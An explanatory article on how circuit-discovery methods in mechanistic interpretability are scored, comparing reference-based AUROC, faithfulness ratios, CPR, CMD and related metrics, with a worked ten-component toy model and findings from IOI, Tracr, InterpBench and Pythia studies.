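# When metrics for scoring a recovered explanation against a reference disagree

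## What is being scored: circuits, ablation and a small example

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which internal parts of a neural network produce a behavior, and how they compute it. Its methods produce explanations, which can be a ranking of the model's parts by importance, a wiring diagram of the parts that matter (a circuit), a set of learned features, or a description in plain text. Much of this work is motivated by safety, because seeing how a model computes its answers may let researchers find harmful behavior that ordinary testing misses.

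An explanation can be wrong, so researchers score it, using quite different methods. Some compare the recovered explanation with a reference, an explanation they take as correct because human analysts published it or because someone built the model to contain it. Others switch off everything in the model that the explanation leaves out and measure whether the model still behaves as before. A smaller group gives the explanation to a person or an AI agent to use in a task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribute much of the difficulty in comparing methods to incompatible metrics. These scores often rank the same methods differently, so anyone choosing a method for safety work needs to know which score, if any, predicts that the method will help catch unsafe behavior.

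### A language model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and two kinds of component add to this vector at each layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, while MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at a single position. At any layer, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far.

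Because the contributions add up, researchers can draw the model as a graph in which each head and each MLP is a node. An edge runs from one node to a later one whenever the output of the first forms part of the input of the second, and in a transformer that means an edge to every later node. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards but still the usual test subject, has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Analysts choose how detailed to make the graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a finer graph could separate the three inputs of an attention head (query, key and value), give every neuron its own node, or repeat the nodes for each token position.

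A circuit is a part of this graph that the analyst claims carries out one behavior. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually measure its success by the logit difference, which is the raw score the model assigns to "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behavior in GPT-2 small with 26 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. Two of the classes are name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong one (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, 2026).

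Two other tasks come up often. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In Docstring, a small four-layer model must supply the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the published circuits as 963 edges for IOI, 235 for Greater-Than and 24 for Docstring.

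These sizes depend on whether one counts nodes or edges. Two circuits with the same components but different wiring have the same list of nodes, which is why Geng and colleagues work mostly with edges. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), treats a node as equivalent to all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of nodes looks large next to one made of edges. When Geng and colleagues applied this rule to a reference circuit, it grew from 30 listed edges to 587.

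### Ablation

To learn what a component does, researchers ablate it: they replace its signal with something else, let the rest of the model compute as usual, and see what happens to the output. The same operation isolates a circuit. The researcher keeps the circuit's edges and ablates all the others, so that each node receives the sum, over its incoming edges, of

k · z + (1 − k) · z′

where z is the signal the edge carries in the current run, z′ is the replacement, and k is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other. With every k at 1 this is the ordinary model. With every k at 0 it is the empty circuit, which receives nothing but replacements. In between, the components of the circuit keep computing, but some of their inputs have changed, so their own outputs may differ from those in the intact model.

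There are three common choices for z′. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average signal over a set of prompts. Resampling uses the component's signal on another prompt, either a random one from the same task or a corrupted version of the original. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues corrupt the prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely as answers.

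The choice matters because a replacement can do two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the intended effect and removes the information that the component carried about this prompt. Spoofing is a side effect in which the replacement adds false information. The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the false information may conflict with the remaining signals and push later components into states that never occurred in training.

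To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. No constant contains information about the prompt, so this one deletes as much as zero or the mean does, and any extra damage from those must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the least damaging constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling on random prompts. At least on this task, most of the damage from the usual ablations came from spoofing.

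Researchers have not settled on a single replacement. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because, they argue, zeros and averages take the model too far from any state it would really be in. But on two very small models compiled from known programs, their search algorithm did poorly with resampling and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

### How the methods find a circuit

With tens of thousands of edges, nobody can test every possible subset. The discovery methods take various shortcuts.

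Edge activation patching (EActP) ablates one edge at a time and records how much the metric changes. It measures each effect exactly but requires a separate model run for every edge.

Conmy and colleagues introduced the algorithm ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts from the full graph and works backward from the output, permanently deleting each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On the Greater-Than task, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

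Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the many runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's signal by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric responds to a very small change in that signal. This scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. The estimate is rough, and on Docstring it tracked the measured effects only weakly (R² = 0.27).

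EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. This avoids a problem with EAP, which can give an edge a score near zero because the gradient is near zero at the clean prompt, even though replacing the whole signal would change the output substantially.

Learned-mask methods use training to search for a small set of edges that preserves the model's output. Each edge gets a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept), which training adjusts. Edge-SP, one of the methods Geng and colleagues compare, applies to edges an older technique for masking components. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), from Li and Janson, uses randomly chosen partial ablations to learn the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit.

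Information flow routes (IFR) do not use ablation. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, run the model once, trace back from the prediction, and keep an edge if its vector lies close to the sum it feeds into. On a batch of 50 IOI prompts, the method took 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC.

Most of these methods rank edges by giving each one a score. The user then chooses a cutoff in the ranking to get a circuit. ACDC differs slightly in that each threshold produces its own circuit, but the user still controls the circuit's size by choosing the threshold.

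### What each score measures

Five scores account for most of the disagreements. Each one corresponds to a different question:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): does the method rank the edges of the reference above the other edges?
- Faithfulness: with everything else ablated, does the circuit behave like the full model?
- Completeness: does the circuit contain everything the model uses, so that ablating it removes the behavior?
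- Minimality: is the circuit free of parts it does not need?
- Usefulness: does a person or agent succeed at a task more often with the explanation than without it?

Terminology varies across papers. Barez and colleagues, for instance, call a circuit causally sufficient if it reproduces the behavior on its own and causally necessary if ablating it degrades the behavior. Of the five scores, only AUROC requires a reference, and only usefulness involves someone trying to use the explanation.

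### A model with ten components

A toy model small enough to work out by hand makes the differences easier to see. It has ten components, named A, B, C, N and Z1 to Z6, and its output is

max(A, B) + C + N

| Component | Role | Value on a normal input |
|---|---|---|
| A | main path | 6 |
| B | backup for A | 6 |
| C | helper | 4 |
| N | suppressor, which lowers the output | −2 |
| Z1 to Z6 | none | no effect on the output |

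The example sets every ablated component to 0, so there is no replacement value to choose. The full model outputs 6 + 4 − 2 = 8, and the empty circuit outputs 0. Each component connects only to the output, so keeping a node is the same as keeping its edge. The reference is {A, B, C, N}, the four components that can affect the result.

The example includes the backup and the suppressor because real models have both. Barez and colleagues point to redundant pathways as one reason it is hard to find a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient. Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute size of their scores to avoid losing important components that make performance worse.

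The methods above have trouble even with this small model. If a researcher ablates one component at a time, as in EActP, removing C lowers the output from 8 to 4, and removing N raises it to 10. Removing A changes nothing, because B takes its place in the maximum, and removing B changes nothing either. The main path therefore gets the same score as the six idle components, although ablating A and B together would cut the output to 2. Mueller and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of methods that test edges independently, because the separate effects may not predict the joint effect.

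A search that deletes as it goes, like ACDC, gets a different result. If it tests B first, the output stays at 8, so it removes B. When it then tests A, the output falls to 2, so it keeps A. If it had started with A, it would have kept B instead. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of testing affected their results.

Now take three imaginary methods that rank the ten components as follows, from most to least important.

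| Method | Ranking | Top three | Reference component left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | A, C, N, Z1, Z2, Z3, Z4, Z5, Z6, B | A, C, N | B, the backup |
| Method 2 | A, B, N, Z1, C, Z2, Z3, Z4, Z5, Z6 | A, B, N | C, the helper |
| Method 3 | A, C, B, Z1, Z2, Z3, Z4, Z5, Z6, N | A, C, B | N, the suppressor |

The simplest way to compare them with the reference is by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected components that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the method selected. If each method returns its top three components, every selection lies inside the reference and contains three of its four components, so the methods tie with a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/4.

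The three methods also tie at four components, where each adds Z1 and precision drops to 3/4. At five, Method 2 adds C and reaches a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/4, while the other two have a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/4. Only the cutoff changes between these comparisons. At the top three, precision and recall count a missing backup, a missing helper and a missing suppressor as the same error, one component out of four, although the model's output depends on each of them in a different way.

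## Where reference explanations come from and how far to trust them

The reference for the ten-component model was certain because the example started from its formula. A trained language model comes with no formula, so researchers either use a circuit that analysts have worked out by hand or build a model around a circuit they chose in advance. Building the model gives more certainty about the circuit, but these models are much smaller and simpler than the ones people want to understand.

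### Circuits published by human analysts

Geng and colleagues use published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym. In the Acronym task, GPT-2 small predicts the letters of a three-letter acronym, and the published circuit has eight attention heads.

Analysts find such circuits by ablating individual components, tracing the effects back from the output, and working out what each component does. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that choosing zero, mean or resampling ablation can change which circuit an analyst recovers from the same model and task. The level of detail matters too. The published account of IOI lists heads, while most discovery methods return edges, so anyone who scores edges must first decide which connections between those heads belong to the reference.

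Even a careful analysis can miss things. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Researchers had proposed that these heads explain how models learn from their prompts, but later work had to modify the hypothesis even for small models with only attention layers. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that the published IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. A published circuit is therefore a well-tested hypothesis about the model, and a method that disagrees with it may be right.

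### Programs compiled into transformers

Lindner and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by writing the algorithm first. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer components. Tracr compiles operations that change the value at each position separately into MLPs, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads, which select the positions to read from and average the values there.

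One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The first operation marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not. The second averages the marks up to the current position. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model needs one MLP layer for the marks and one attention head for the average.

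Tracr produces the weights by listing every value each variable can take, translating each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block, and assigning the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. The researcher therefore knows what the model computes and where.

This guarantee covers only a very artificial kind of model. Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero. It also has no superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar": a method that fails them has a problem, but one that passes may still fail on a real model.

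They also tried to make the models more realistic, but the guarantee can easily fail when this is done. They trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all the other weights fixed, so that the compressed model would match the original at every layer as well as at the output. On a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The original model stored each number's place in the sorted list as a category, with a separate dimension for every possible place, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single quantity. The program's annotations therefore no longer described exactly how the model sorted.

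### Models trained to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers trained by ordinary gradient descent, but with extra penalties that force each one to use a chosen circuit. For 85 of the models, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The training relies on interchange interventions, another name for resampling ablation. Since each component of the circuit corresponds to a variable in the program, the researchers can swap in a value from another input in both the network and the program, and see what the output ought to be. The training then combines three penalties:

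- The behavior loss penalizes wrong answers when nobody intervenes.
- The interchange loss applies after a swap inside the circuit, and penalizes any difference between the network's output and the program's output after the same swap.
- The strictness loss applies after a swap outside the circuit, and penalizes any departure from the correct answer for the original input.

An earlier training method used interchange interventions without the strictness loss. Gupta and colleagues explain its weakness with a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of its nodes. Even if the network gives perfect answers and the chosen node responds correctly to every interchange intervention, the other two nodes can still influence the output, so the supposed circuit would be only part of the real one.

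They trained each model until it passed both kinds of swap test on 100% of validation inputs, then measured how often a swap at each node changed the answer. Nodes outside the circuit often affected the answer in models trained without the strictness loss. In models trained with it, those nodes had little effect, and the pattern of effects resembled that of the original Tracr models.

The check gave the same result with mean ablation, but with zero ablation, nodes outside the circuit did affect the output. Gupta and colleagues allow that their circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The results probably differ because their strictness loss lets an outside component add a constant to the output. The constant is the same for every input, so no swap will reveal it. Mean ablation also leaves the constant in place, but zero ablation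 removes it. Whether such a component belongs in the circuit depends on whether the circuit should include everything the model needs or only the parts that respond to the input.

Two other features of the benchmark affect how to interpret its scores. In the IOI model, each step of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer of the network, so the reference can't be used to check which head within the layer performs that step. The training also left the models with very small gradients. Gupta and colleagues think this could explain why the gradient-based EAP did poorly on their benchmark while ACDC did well. If so, part of the difference between the methods comes from how the test models were made. However, EAP-IG also uses gradients, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

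### How well the references reproduce their models

A reference should at least reproduce the behavior it is supposed to explain. Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts per task that they had not used for anything else. They kept the reference circuit, resampled everything outside it, and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer was wrong. For Greater-Than, they instead checked whether the predicted year came after the starting year.

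| Reference | Model | Size | Held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 963 edges | 99.00% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 235 edges | 99.67% (later year predicted) |
| Acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 87.67% |
| Docstring | four-layer attention-only model | 24 edges | 34.00% |
| InterpBench, ten tasks | small purpose-trained transformers | 72 to 587 edges | 97.33% to 100% |

The published Docstring circuit's output matches the full model's only about one time in three. With the same number of edges, three automated methods did slightly better on average (Edge-SP 37.19%, ACDC 35.99% and EAP-IG 34.50%), while EAP did worse at 27.93%. A score that rewards closeness to the published circuit would count some of these small improvements as errors.

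The published circuit still isn't arbitrary, since average agreement fell to 10.87% when Geng and colleagues replaced 18 of its 24 edges with edges from elsewhere in the model. No method averaged far above 34%, so the more likely problem is that 24 edges are too few to reproduce the behavior under this kind of ablation.

High agreement is also limited evidence. The IOI figure comes from prompts with a single ordering of the two names, so it is little evidence of how the circuit behaves on the inputs where others have seen it fail. More importantly, a circuit can agree with the model without being the mechanism the model uses. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by EAP-IG matched or exceeded the reference's average agreement, in one case by 99.79% to 97.33%, even though the reference is the circuit that training forced into the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their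 measure tests behavior and cannot establish that a circuit is the actual mechanism. The 34% for Docstring is therefore good reason to doubt its reference, but the 99% for IOI is weaker reason to trust the IOI reference.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

In the ten-component model, where B is a backup for A, the circuits {A, C, N} and {B, C, N} both output 8, the same as the full model. Adding the missing A or B to either circuit doesn't change the output, nor does adding any of the six idle components. Of the 1,024 possible subsets, 192 reproduce the output exactly, because there are three ways to include at least one of A and B and 64 ways to choose among the idle components. Even without the idle components, three circuits remain, and the output alone is not enough to determine which is correct.

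Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same thing in trained networks. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes researchers' tests. They checked for this in networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation.

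Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

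Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They again tested these with interchange interventions, which required a swap in the network to have the same effect as the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. This result is more serious than the circuit count because interchange interventions test the internal steps as well as the final answer.

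As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect leveled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

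Some of these numbers come from a lenient test, in which a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right binary answer, even if its exact output differed from the full network's. The networks also had far more capacity than XOR requires, and a language model that must do thousands of things at once may have less room for alternatives. Still, the result shows that passing the usual tests does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity, such as preferring the smallest circuit, could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

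They leave open how much this matters. Any explanation that works may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but understanding the model requires stricter tests. Control can also require knowing more than one working explanation. In the ten-component model, someone who knew only the circuit {A, C, N} might ablate A to disable the main path, unaware of the backup.

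### Non-uniqueness in language models

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the problem extends to real language models. They gave a simple copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains five tokens followed by a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again. The model must predict the target token next.

They kept the task the same and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. For each model and condition, they drew three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. Nearly all passed the usual tests. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most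 0.44% in the others.

The circuits still looked quite different from each other. The researchers measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. For two circuits from the same band, average overlap ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. For circuits from different bands, it was only slightly lower, at 0.763 and 0.366.

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.385 each contain about 56% of the other's edges. If one were the reference, the other would have a precision of about 56%, even though the same method found both on the same task in the same model.

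Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the small additional difference between bands meant that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. They took the edges that appeared in all five conditions as a core and added the edges that ACDC had found in only one band. If the added edges did something specific to that band, they should have helped only there. Instead, they helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three runs, which suggests that these edges were mostly a by-product of the search.

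A larger core of edges that most of the conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This non-uniqueness is milder than the kind Méloux and colleagues found, because their explanations contradicted one another, while the Pythia circuits shared a core and differed in extra edges that could replace each other. The result also suggests that repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs is a practical way to build better references. Doing this raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

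A negative result could also mean that the tests were too weak to detect real differences. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring the model to copy from the prompt and the other to recall a memorized answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the same procedure found differences in both structure and function. The study did not look for differences between token positions or between features within a component, so specialization at that level remains possible.

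The level of detail again had a large effect on a circuit's apparent accuracy. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a node if the circuit contains any one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A reference that analysts validated node by node may therefore perform well largely because of edges that nobody identified as important.

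### When the model solves the task another way

A different problem arises when the reference comes from the task rather than the model. Faber and colleagues raised it for graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). These networks take a graph, such as a molecule drawn as atoms and bonds, and assign it a label. An explanation of such a network usually marks the parts of the graph that led to the label. To create a reference, researchers plant a pattern in some of the graphs, train a network to detect it, and expect a good explanation to mark the pattern.

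A network may not rely on the pattern planted in its data as the reference explanation, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that scoring against the pattern is then incorrect. The paper adds that some benchmarks are too easy, because even randomly chosen nodes or edges can recover the reference.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three types of network on a standard benchmark where the task is to tell graphs containing a house-shaped pattern from graphs containing a ring of five nodes. All three reached perfect accuracy. They then used integrated gradients to score the importance of each node, and computed the AUROC of those scores against the planted pattern. One network, GIN, had a perfect AUROC of 1.0, while another, GESN, had 0.776.

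GESN's lower score may come from the choice of reference rather than from integrated gradients working badly on GESN. Fontanesi and colleagues found that the two classes also differed in their average number of connections per node, which was 2.00 for the rings and 2.08 for the houses. A network could get every answer right by using that difference and ignoring the shapes. When they kept the same networks and explanation method but made a new reference from the nodes with more than three connections, GESN's score rose to 1.0 and GIN's fell to 0.412. Three of the four benchmarks they examined allowed this second solution.

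AUROC did not always identify the learned rule as clearly. On another benchmark, integrated gradients explanations of GIN scored 0.863 against the planted pattern and 1.0 against the alternative, although Fontanesi and colleagues believe that GIN had learned the planted pattern. They attribute the discrepancy to how gradients behave when nodes carry no meaningful features. Tracr and InterpBench leave less doubt about which algorithm a model uses, because they build the chosen algorithm into the model rather than assuming that ordinary training will produce it.

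### What a low score can mean

When a method scores badly against a reference, the method may be at fault, the reference may be wrong, or the method may have found an equally good alternative. Checking how well the recovered and reference circuits each reproduce the model helps to tell these cases apart. On one InterpBench task, EAP's circuits matched the model on only 25.82% of answers, while a reference of the same size matched it on 100%, so the fault lies with the method. On Docstring, the reference matches the model on only 34% of answers, so a low score against it is weak evidence about any method.

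If the recovered circuit and the reference circuit both reproduce the model's answers well, comparing answers won't show which is better. Running the method several times shows how much its output varies by chance, and testing each circuit on the other's prompts shows whether the two are interchangeable. If they are, the recovered circuit scored low because a different working circuit happened to become the reference.

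## Faithfulness: does the circuit alone behave like the model?

Geng and colleagues scored the published circuits by counting matching answers. Most circuit research uses a finer measure, faithfulness, which is based on how much of the behavior remains when only the circuit is left. Faithfulness needs no reference, but researchers must make several other choices to measure it, and those choices can change a circuit's score a great deal.

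### The ratio and its terms

Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model shows the behavior, for example by the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Its value is m(full) for the intact model, m(C) when only the circuit remains, and m(∅) for the empty circuit. The denominator is the whole effect to be explained, and f is the share of it that the circuit recovers. f is 0 when m(C) equals m(∅) and 1 when the circuit matches the model, but it can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

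In the ten-component model, m(full) is 8 and m(∅) is 0, so f is the circuit's output divided by 8. At three components, the methods no longer tie:

- Method 1 keeps A, C and N, which output 6 + 4 − 2 = 8, so f is 1.0.
- Method 2 keeps A, B and N, which output 6 − 2 = 4, so f is 0.5.
- Method 3 keeps A, C and B, which output 6 + 4 = 10, so f is 1.25.

The missing backup costs nothing, the missing helper halves the score, and the missing suppressor pushes it above 1.

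The value of m(∅) depends on the ablation. If every edge carries its signal from the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit gives the same output as the intact model on that prompt. For IOI, that makes the two names about equally likely, so m(∅) is close to 0. Wang and colleagues left m(∅) out when they scored their IOI circuit, which should make little difference on that task but could matter on others.

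The baseline also has to match the test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit made of MLP neurons by ablating the other neurons from layer 16 onward, leaving the attention heads and earlier layers intact, but its baseline ablates every head and neuron. A circuit with no neurons would still have the heads and earlier layers, so it would probably score above 0. Part of any circuit's score then comes from components that weren't selected.

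### What to measure

The logit difference is only one choice for m. When several tokens count as correct, such as any singular verb, researchers often use the probability difference, which is the total probability of the correct tokens minus that of the incorrect ones. Some researchers report the difference between m(full) and m(C) instead of a ratio.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's full set of predictions with the circuit's. It is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the model's probability for each token and q is the circuit's. A value of 0 means the predictions match perfectly. Geng and colleagues used answer agreement, which is a cruder measure.

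These measures can disagree about which of two circuits is closer to the model. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the model's logit difference is 4, and the empty circuit's is 0. One of the two circuits being compared has a logit difference of 1 and the other has 8.

| Measure | Circuit with a difference of 1 | Circuit with a difference of 8 | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap in logit difference | 3 | 4 | 0 |
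| f from logit difference | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1 |
| f from probability difference | 0.48 | 1.04 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Same top answer | yes | yes | yes |

The second circuit is further from the model by logit difference but much closer by probability difference and KL divergence, because changes in logits barely affect probabilities once a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Both circuits score the same on answer agreement.

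KL divergence works for any task because it doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers. It has no fixed upper limit, though, so a value is hard to interpret by itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure faithfulness with KL divergence and report accuracy separately. They compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets.

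Rounding can also make the divergence infinite. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that it sometimes turned very small probabilities into exact zeros. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference because earlier experiments favored it, but they concede that "no choice of m is perfect".

### Why a circuit can score above 1

Method 3 scored 1.25 because its circuit lacks the suppressor. Circuits from trained models also score above 1 whenever the parts outside the circuit, on balance, work against the answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of up to 50 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. For 15 of the prompts, the circuit reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median number of neurons needed was 12. At 20 neurons, average faithfulness was 1.01, so some circuits must have produced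 the answer more strongly than the full model did.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task, and for them 1.25 is a good result. Others wanted every component with a measurable effect, including those that make performance worse, so for them 1.25 is an error of 0.25. Some studies mixed the two aims, searching for both helpful and harmful components but using a score that suited only the helpful ones.

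### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two scores. Both also remove the need to choose a cutoff, because they cover circuits of every size. If C_k is the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the components that promote a behavior, and CMD for explaining everything the model does to produce it, including when the behavior is undesirable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from the organizers of a competition based on the benchmark, gives the same advice.

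Testing every possible size is impractical, so the benchmark uses ten: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It then estimates the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighboring points with straight lines.

Most of the circuit sizes are small, but the stretch from 20% to 100% makes up about 80% of the area, while the stretch from 0.1% to 1% makes up less than 1%. The last point is the full model, where f is always 1. So a ranking whose circuits all scored 0 until the whole model was back would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings got these same scores on IOI in GPT-2 small.

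For the ten-component model, a plain average over sizes 1 to 10 can stand in for the integrals.

| Method | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Sizes 5 to 9 | Size 10 | Mean f (CPR-style) | Mean distance from 1 (CMD-style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Method 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
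| Method 3 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.175 | 0.225 |

Method 3 has the best CPR-style score but the worst CMD-style score, where Method 1 does best. Method 3's CPR-style lead over Method 1 comes entirely from its circuits of sizes 3 to 9, which still lack the suppressor. Method 1's mean of exactly 1.00 is also slightly misleading, because its shortfall at size 1 is cancelled by an equal overshoot at size 2.

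The benchmark adds a further complication by using different circuits for CPR and CMD. Many methods give negative scores to edges that hurt performance. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues take the edges with the highest scores, which leaves the negative ones until last, while for CMD they take the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Suppose a method assigns 6 to A, 4 to C, −2 to N and 0 to everything else. Sorting these values by absolute value, with ties broken the right way, gives Method 1's ranking, while sorting them from highest to lowest gives Method 3's. The method would get the best result on both scores, 1.175 on the first and 0.05 on the second, although neither ranking achieves both.

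Ordering edges by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, can include too many negative edges and make the circuit less faithful. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry to the competition, tries to correct this by first reserving a portion of the circuit for the most positive edges. But the signs are not always reliable. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges scored positive on some of ten samples and negative on others.

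The conflict between CPR and CMD is large in practice. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) compares its own discovery method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot, but its CMD averaged about 0.92, against about 0.24 for JuntaLearner. On CMD, MAttr did worse than the useless ranking described above, which would get 0.75.

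Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object that small circuits count for too little, since a circuit is meant to locate a behavior in a few components. They propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which caps f at 1 and averages it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1% to 2% of the components counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. They compare two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in a Qwen model. One recovers the behavior early, while the other stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the components and then overshoots.

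| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

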